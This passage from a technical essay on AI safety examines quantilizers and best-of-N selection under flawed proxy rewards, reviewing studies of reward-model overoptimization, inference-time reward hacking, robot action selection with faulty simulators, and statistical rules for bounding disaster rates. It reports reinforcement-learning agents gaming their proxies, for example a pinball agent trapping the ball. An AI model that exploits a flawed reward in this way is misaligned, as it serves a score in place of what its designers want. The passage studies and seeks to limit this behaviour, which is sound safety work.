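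Designers can also extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each of a few hundred test queries will produce a bad answer. They take the ten riskiest queries, fit a straight line to risk against rarity on suitably transformed scales, and extend the line to much larger numbers of queries. The line is based on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

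That is enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but it is a rough basis for choosing q. A tenfold error in the failure rate is as large as the change in the harm ceiling between q = 0.1 and q = 0.01. In Jones and colleagues' tests of worst-query risk, their method's estimate was too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a later downturn, because a small enough group of badly overrated answers would barely change the sample.

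A quantilizer's designers don't need to rule out large errors among the very highest-scoring actions completely, because the quantilizer samples at random from the whole top q fraction of the base distribution. Suppose they know nothing about the top 0.001% of the base distribution except that no overestimate exceeds 10. At q = 0.1, those actions make up one ten-thousandth of the fraction sampled and can add at most 0.001 to the average loss. At q = 0.01, they can add up to 0.01. These amounts are small if the designers care only about average utility. But if every one of those actions were a disaster, the disaster rate would be one in 10,000 at q = 0.1, which would use up the entire earlier harm budget, and one in 1,000 at q = 0.01.

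## What happened when systems selected harder on imperfect scores

Carey tested whether narrowing the quantile q improves results by comparing quantilizers at several values of q in three simulated tasks. In each task, the quantilizer worked from a flawed proxy utility, and Carey judged it by a separate true utility.

### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

| Task | Proxy utility | True utility | Human demonstrations |
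|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish line quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a hopping robot | Average forward lean | Length of the attempt plus distance traveled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained neural networks to copy only the top fraction q. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the paper gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 when describing its methods. For comparison, Carey also trained one network to copy all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy.

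The reinforcement learning agents all scored well on the proxy and badly on the true utility. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat these agents in all three tasks.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but the wider quantiles gave no substantial improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball should have been the most favorable case, since it was the only task where true utility could never exceed the proxy, as Taylor's guarantee requires.

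A shortage of data may partly explain this. At q = 0.01, the networks had about 38 demonstrations to copy in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey points out that a network trained on a sample only approximates the top slice, so it can fall short of the guarantee. A system that draws fresh actions and filters them avoids this problem.

The Hopper results show that a narrow quantile can work well even with a crude proxy. But Carey never varied proxy quality within a task, so these experiments can't show whether a quantilizer should use a narrower quantile when its proxy is better.

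### Why best-of-N is close to a quantilizer

Researchers have varied both the proxy and the strength of selection in best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. An answer can win only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draw. *BOND* (2024) gives the exact formula. Best-of-N multiplies an answer's original probability by

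p≤^(N−1) × [1 + (p</p≤) + (p</p≤)² + … + (p</p≤)^(N−1)],

where p< is the chance that a random answer scores lower than this one, and p≤ is the chance that it scores no higher. The bracket has N terms, none larger than 1, so the whole factor is at most N. Best-of-N therefore obeys the cost bound with q = 1/N.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always returns an answer from the top tenth, while best-of-10 does so only 65% of the time, because sometimes none of its ten draws lands there. But both return an answer from the top 0.1% about 1% of the time. Best-of-10 is therefore almost as likely to return a badly overrated answer from the very top, and it gets less benefit from the good answers below. Its failures are good evidence about quantilizers, although the best N for best-of-N need not equal 1/q for the best q.

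### Whether better reward models moved the peak

Later experiments followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large model and used them as proxies to choose among answers from a GPT-3 model.

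As N rose, the average true reward rose, peaked and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). β fell steadily as the reward models grew, so larger reward models allowed harder selection before the true reward began to fall. More training data also helped, though less regularly. Increasing the size of the model that generated the answers from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

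The formula also implies that designers who tune N by average true reward could set it far too high before noticing. If the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to N of about 147, doubling N from there reduces the gain over the original model by less than 1%. Raising N tenfold reduces the gain by about 6%, but it also raises the upper bound on harm tenfold.

They would also need the true reward in order to fit α and β. Gao and colleagues looked for a shortcut by testing whether proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons can withstand the same amount of selection, but found only weak evidence that they can.

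The 6-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judgment was also doubtful. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer that the proxy scored highest was "A sponge" among ten answers, and one about potholes among 30,000. The larger model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so the recorded true reward rose even though the answer was worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used more recent models to study how much selection a given amount of training data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of that model's comparisons, and each then selected among up to 8,192 answers.

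Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the others. The best of m bell-curve draws is on average at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the limited data cap the possible gain at about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations, where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The KL divergence K from the original model separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. They conclude that K should grow in proportion to the logarithm of pM.

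Even slow growth in K can mean fast growth in N, because K grows only as the logarithm of N. Their upper and lower bounds let N grow at a rate between √M and M. With 500 times as much data, N could rise between 22-fold and 500-fold, and the ceiling on harm would rise by the same factor. The attainable gain would rise by only 37% if every comparison is relevant to every prompt.

In the experiments, the best true reward did grow roughly as √(ln M), even when about a third of the preference labels were wrong. Designers always know how many comparisons they have, so this rule is the easiest to apply without the true reward. But the fits test only the peak's height, not its location, and Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find each peak.

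### Why an average measure of quality can miss the peak

Gui and colleagues explain where the peak falls. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, so its average true reward depends entirely on how good the answers are at each rank. If the bad answers occupy only the top fraction δ of the ranking, they have little effect until N approaches 1/δ. A better proxy therefore moves the peak to a larger N if it confines the bad answers to a smaller top fraction or removes them from the top.

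Wahi illustrates this with a toy system with a few possible outputs. One proxy overrates bad outputs that the system rarely produces at first. As N rises to 4,096, the average true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. Another proxy overrates an output that selection reaches much sooner. True reward is then highest at N = 1, so any selection does harm. The largest overestimate is 0.9 for both proxies, so designers who knew only that figure could not tell which proxy was safe to use with moderate selection.

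Correlation with the true reward has a similar weakness, because it can overstate the gain from selecting harder. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) proves that when scores and true rewards jointly follow a bell curve, a proxy with correlation ρ achieves a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect score would give, for any number of draws N. In that case, a better proxy increases the gain from each extra draw, but the true reward keeps rising with N, so there is no optimal N to shift. In a simulation with errors that selection could exploit, a proxy with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect score's gain at N = 4,096, instead of the roughly 0.50 that its correlation would have led designers to expect.

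Optimizing for a poor proxy doesn't always make results worse, however. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model was trained for 80 steps on mathematics problems with a reward that checked only the format of its answers. It produced the right format 97% of the time, and its accuracy improved about a third as much as it did with a reward for correct answers. The experiment used training instead of best-of-N, and a longer run might have had a different result.

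### Finding the best N with a sample of true rewards

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate the best N. The paper describes four ways true reward can change as N rises: it can keep improving, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A finite best N above 1 exists only when true reward rises and then falls.

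Their method, HedgeTune, starts with a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1, and writes r(u) for the true reward at each rank. Best-of-N picks an answer at rank u with density N·u^(N−1). Raising N slightly moves probability away from ranks below e^(−1/N) and toward ranks above it. HedgeTune looks for the N at which the true reward gained equals the true reward lost:

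∫ r(u)(1 + N ln u)u^(N−1) du = 0.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the proxy score's percentile written as a fraction. The reward is scaled to peak at 1, which it does around the 92nd percentile, and it falls to zero at the top. A single draw has an average true reward of 0.19. When the draw with the highest proxy score is chosen from N draws, the average reaches 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then drops to 0.27 at N = 100.

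The next calculation applies a quantilizer to the same rewards. In this example, its best q is about 0.135, which gives an average true reward of 0.80, higher than best-of-12 gives. Its ceiling on harm is also lower, because it makes no answer more than 7.4 times as likely as before, compared with a limit of 12 for best-of-12. Because the quantilizer does best with milder selection, a team that set q to 1 divided by the best N would select too hard.

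HedgeTune relies on there being at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state that this holds for any bounded true reward, but that claim is too strong. Under a later theorem by Gui and colleagues, best-of-N can have as many turning points as the curve of true reward against rank.

There can be more than one turning point. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, as are those in the top 0.1%, and all others are worthless. The chance of a good answer rises from 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, falls to about 5% at N = 45, then climbs to 63% at N = 1,000. A method that looks for one turning point could select the peak at N = 3 or even the trough. But if true reward rises with rank up to some point and then falls, there is only one peak, and stopping at the first decline is correct.

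The method also needs true rewards for enough of the highest-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting true rewards once, from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If designers label 1,000 answers at random, only about ten will be in the top 1% by proxy score, which has most of the influence on the result when N is 100, so they would have little basis for choosing between N = 100 and N = 200.

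In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In half the cases, they made 25% of the labels wrong. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

The classic pattern, in which true reward rises and then falls as N grows, was clearest when the proxies had noisy labels or little training data. But more data did not reliably move the peak to a larger N, so nobody could have chosen the right N for these proxies from the size of their training sets. With some proxies, true reward fell from the start, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may show up at small N. In other cases, including one with 80,000 noisy comparisons, true reward stayed flat or fell before rising at large N.

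### Robots that chose among up to 75 actions

The clearest evidence about harm comes from a November 2026 paper on best-of-N steering by Khattar, Liu and colleagues. They studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulated benchmark of 60 tasks, the robot had to move objects while following safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each one, giving equal weight to predicted safety and progress.

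The researchers added three kinds of error to the scoring simulator and left the robot's actual environment unchanged. One error moved the predicted positions of objects at random, typically by about 10 centimeters in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table also includes a softer rule that picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(β × score), after adjusting for the spread of the scores. A lower β makes the candidates' probabilities more equal.

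| Scoring | Safe completion, top score | Violations, top score | Safe completion, softer rule | Violations, softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% | – | – |
| Accurate simulator, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Arm responds too weakly, N = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly, N = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 7.2% |
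| Objects in the wrong place, N = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 8.2% |

Selecting actions with a simulator that modeled the arm badly kept most of the improvement in safe completion, but selecting with one that misplaced objects lost nearly all of it. Across the whole benchmark, selecting with a flawed simulator still did no worse than taking the first action proposed.

Some groups of tasks did have worse outcomes at higher N. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving people fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The decline remained when the researchers ran more repetitions, but they chose this group after seeing the results. The predicted score also fell over this range, so this is not a clear case of the proxy rising while the outcome gets worse.

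The softer rule improved safe completion by about four percentage points, but these improvements are only one and a half times their standard error, by the usual formula for 600 episodes per setting, so chance could explain them. The best β was lower for misplaced objects than for the other errors, which fits the idea that a worse proxy calls for milder selection. But the researchers found these values by observing what the robot did, and no single β was best for every error and outcome.

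The study also counted actions that the scoring simulator predicted were safe but that broke a rule in the accurate simulator. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the number of decisions that selected such an action rose from 17 to 50 when the arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. With misplaced objects, the number rose from 95 to 161, even under a rule that rejected every action with a predicted violation. These increases are well below the fifteenfold rise in the cost bound's ceiling. Still, designers who had only the flawed predictions could not have filtered out these actions.

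Refitting the weights on safety and progress with accurate scores did not always produce a better rule either. For the two arm errors, the researchers fitted the weights on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. The new weights helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly, but when it responded too weakly, they lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. For misplaced objects, the fitting procedure gave predicted safety no weight, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

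## Rules that narrow the quantile only under conditions

Designers can narrow the quantile q only as far as a harm budget allows, or only after checking the actions that a narrower quantile would favor. Other rules exclude the highest-scoring actions, or use data from a trusted system to calculate how far a new system may depart from the trusted one.

### One limit from harm and one from error

The harm budget requires q to be at least h/H, the human disaster rate divided by the highest acceptable rate. The average error k determines which q has the highest guaranteed value. The simplest conditional rule computes h/H and this best q, then uses the larger. Guaranteed value rises as q increases toward the best q and falls after that, so if the budget rules out the best q, the smallest q within the budget is the best one left.

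For example, if people cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions and the designers will accept one in 2,000, q must be at least 0.02. The next calculation uses scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, for which the best q is √(2k).

| Average error k | q from error | q from harm | q used | Ceiling on disasters | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 |
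| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.98 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9875 |

In the last row, the harm limit lowers the guarantee very little. Narrowing to 0.01 would raise the guarantee only to 0.99 and would double the ceiling on disasters. With the same k but exponential scores, however, the harm limit cuts the guarantee from 9.9 to 4.9, and with Pareto scores, from 20,000 to 14. Teams with scores like these will be the most tempted to raise H.

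The two limits use different evidence, which gives some protection against mistakes. If the designers underestimate k because they measured it on ordinary actions, the harm limit still holds, since it doesn't depend on the proxy. But the rule doesn't correct an underestimate of h. It can also be too strict, because it keeps q at 0.02 even if the new proxy ranks every disaster at the bottom.

### Narrowing in stages

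A team can narrow the quantile below the harm limit if it has direct evidence about the top slice. The bound on expected harm holds for any base distribution, so the team can treat the current top slice as the new base distribution. A quantilizer that samples only the better half of that slice picks each action at most twice as often as before, so its disaster rate can at most double.

Suppose the team in the example labels 30,000 actions from the slice at q = 0.02 and finds no failures. The team can then be 95% confident that the failure rate in that slice is below one in 10,000. With no further labels, it can narrow q fivefold, to 0.004, and stay within its budget of one in 2,000. Using the human record alone, the team could guarantee only that the failure rate at that q is at most one in 400.

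A team whose current guarantee only just meets its limit has to collect more labels before it narrows the quantile. If its limit is one in 10,000 and it has 30,000 clean labels at q = 0.1, halving q weakens the guarantee to one in 5,000. About 15,000 of the old labels fall in the new slice, so another 15,000 clean labels from that slice would bring the guarantee back to one in 10,000.

If the team gets those 15,000 labels by running the system at q = 0.05 and watching what happens, and the failure rate is one in 5,000, it should expect three disasters. Having reviewers judge the proposed actions before the system carries any of them out would be safer, but they would catch only the failures they can recognize in advance.

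Repeated checks also make a false pass more likely. A slice whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of producing 30,000 clean labels. Going from q = 0.1 to 0.0125 takes three halvings and four checks, so the chance of at least one false pass could be close to 20%. To keep that chance below 5%, the team needs about 44,000 clean labels per slice.

Safety engineers use a similar argument for aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights, while tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Regulators can start by asking for confidence in the first six months of service with a small fleet. If no failures occur, that record supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle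 Software* (2026) describes the same approach for self-driving vehicles and calls it "confidence bootstrapping".

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because narrowing q changes which actions the system takes, so about half of the labels stop counting each time q halves. Every past flight still counts as an aircraft fleet grows, because the design stays the same.

### Restarting the count and widening again

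Narrowing in stages works because each new slice lies inside the old one. A new proxy can bring in actions from outside the old slice. A team that had used labels to reach q = 0.004 should therefore return to q = 0.02, where the human record alone keeps it within budget, and restart its label count with any old labels that still apply.

This may be worthwhile even when the new proxy seems clearly better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much an assessor can conclude about new software from the record of the software it replaces. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%, because the assessor's remaining doubts allow for a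 system that always fails. Ten tests without a failure lower this figure to about 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to about 0.1%.

Further clean tests can't bring it below 0.1% unless the assessor also gives the old system some chance of being flawless. Confidence in an improvement therefore can't replace new tests, though it makes the first few count for more.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue against either counting old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, a self-driving vehicle has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 clean summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates, so 30,000 old labels would count as fewer than 3,600 new ones.

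They leave changes to the vehicle's own software for future work, and a new proxy is closer to a software change. A quantilizer's designers may also have little reason to be 90% confident that the new slice is no worse, so restarting the count is the safer default. In the trading example, a proxy three times as accurate put the crash plan in the top slice more often.

The designers should also widen q if the base distribution becomes more dangerous, or if failures in the slice mean that its failure rate could exceed the limit. For example, one failure among 30,000 labels at q = 0.05 means the rate could be as high as one in 6,300. If the limit is one in 10,000, the designers should return to q = 0.1, for which they already have 30,000 clean labels. They should not keep drawing new samples until one is clean. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a single sample of 30,000 has a 5% chance of being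 clean, but ten such samples have a 40% chance of including at least one clean sample.

Widening the quantile can lower the failure rate but can't eliminate failures, because the wider slice still contains every action in the narrower one. If the failure rate at q = 0.05 is one in 1,000, it will be at least one in 2,000 at q = 0.1 and at least one in 20,000 under pure imitation. When failures are that common, the designers need to fix the proxy or block the actions responsible.

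### Removing the highest scores

If the worst overestimates have the highest scores, designers could skip the top 1% of actions and sample from the next 10%.

Under Taylor's assumptions, skipping the top of the quantile makes the guarantee worse. The adversary can put the error anywhere, so the worst-case loss is k/q for every slice of width q. Skipping the top therefore lowers the mean score without lowering that loss. With uniform scores, k = 0.005 and q = 0.1, the guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.89. The ceiling on harm stays at h/q because all the disasters could be in the part that remains.

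In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen describes a method that uses an estimate of each policy's uncertainty in utility and removes the top policies when their estimates are too noisy. After a discussion in the comments, Gillen described the result as similar to quantilizing on a lower bound for each policy's value. For example, a policy that scores 0.95 but might be worth only 0.3 would rank below one that scores 0.9 and is worth at least 0.8.

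Removing the top-scoring actions can help a lot if the designers know where the overestimates begin. In the earlier example where the proxy overrated the top 0.1% of actions by 10, the loss after the improvement was 0.11 at q = 0.1. Skipping those actions would reduce the loss to 0.01 and, with uniform scores, would lower the mean score by only 0.001. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues, where true reward peaks around the 92nd percentile, the best ordinary quantilizer averages 0.80. A slice of the same width that skips the top 2.7% averages 0.88, with the same bound on harm.

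If the highest scores are accurate, though, the rule discards the best actions. The next calculation shows the mean true utility in that case with and without the top 1%, keeping the width of the slice the same.

| Scores | q = 0.1 | q = 0.1, top 1% removed | q = 0.02 | q = 0.02, top 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.30 | 2.97 | 4.91 | 3.96 |
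| Pareto, exponent 2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 7.3 |

The loss is larger at q = 0.02 because the top 1% makes up half of the top 2%. The loss matters most for tasks people rarely manage, such as finding a cure for a disease, where the useful actions may be among the rarest.

Designers could also put the cutoff in the wrong place. Gui and colleagues found that, for some reward models, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. If the bad answers are spread across that eighth, skipping the top 1% would change little.

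A team that has excluded the highest-scoring actions can benefit from a better proxy without narrowing q. If new labels show that the top 1% is now reliable, the team can put those actions back and keep the slice the same width. With Pareto scores and q = 0.1, this raises the mean score from 4.6 to 6.3 and leaves the upper bound on harm at h/q.

### Calibrating the distance from a safe policy

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for using past cases to choose a system's settings so that its average loss stays below a chosen level, α. It needs an upper limit on the loss but makes few other assumptions about how losses are distributed. The original version requires that moving the setting in one direction never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) points out that the method can fail arbitrarily badly without this condition. A quantilizer may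 not meet it, because its failure rate can fall as a smaller q excludes some bad actions, then rise when only the most overrated actions are left.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. It starts with a safe policy whose average loss is at most α and an untested optimized policy. It caps each action's probability under the optimized policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the optimized policy unchanged. β works roughly like 1/q, although rescaling can push an action's probability above the cap.

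The method chooses β from a record of the safe policy's actions and losses. For each β it tries, it weights each recorded loss by how much more likely the capped policy is than the safe policy to take that action, then averages the weighted losses. The average includes one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, to allow for the next, unseen action. The search starts at the smallest β, raises it until the average exceeds α, and keeps the last value that passed. It stops at the first failure because simply picking the most aggressive policy that looked safe would tend to select one whose risk the data understated.

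Prinster and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single record. It is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and α is one in 10,000, the extra term is almost exactly ε. The guarantee is then close to one in 10,000 only if swapping one record typically changes β by much less than 0.01%.

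For a quantilizer with a fixed q, the same check gives all labels in the slice equal weight, so the imaginary failure is one case among m + 1, where m is the number of clean labels. The slice passes at α = 1/10,000 if m is at least 9,999, about a third of the 30,000 labels needed for 95% confidence. The check needs fewer labels because it controls only the average over all the samples the designers might have drawn. A slice with a failure rate of one in 5,000, twice the limit, would still have about a 14% chance of passing with 9,999 labels, compared with about 0.2% with 30,000.

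The proof also doesn't cover using the method to choose q. It assumes that each action's probability changes gradually with the setting, but under a quantilizer an action's probability jumps when the quantile's cutoff passes that action. Designers could instead start with a narrow quantilizer, mix in a little of the base distribution and cap the result. This would produce a blend of imitation and narrow quantilizing, which has a lower mean score than a wider quantilizer with the same limit on how much more likely any action can become.

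The experiments tested much looser limits than a disaster budget would need. In one, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modeled on designing biological molecules. Without the cap, the share of proposals that broke the problem's constraints soon rose above 80%. The cap limited that share, and values of α above 0.6 gave slightly better final results, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. Another experiment, on choosing training data, used α = 0.2. These results are encouraging for frequent, minor mistakes, but they provide little evidence about disasters that must stay rarer than one in 10,000.

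The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, so it doesn't show that a particular action is safe. Prinster and colleagues advise that designers may need to recalibrate if the mix of situations changes.

Another approach lets designers choose from a fixed list of settings even when the loss can rise and fall from one setting to the next. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that the average loss can exceed its target by an amount on the order of √(log(m)/n), where m is here the number of settings and n the number of labeled cases. With ten candidate values of q, 30,000 labels and a constant factor of 1, this excess is about 0.009, roughly 90 times a limit of one in 10,000. Reducing it to that limit would take about 230 million labels. For rare disasters, counting failures in the slice is far more practical.

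*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a guarantee about individual outcomes instead of the average. For each decision, the method gives a minimum utility that the actual utility will meet or exceed with probability 1 − α. But it requires a utility function, which a quantilizer's designers can't write down in full. The guarantee also places no limit on how bad the remaining outcomes can be. In the trading example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks the crash plan 4% of the time, so it could crash the market that often and still meet a 95% guarantee.
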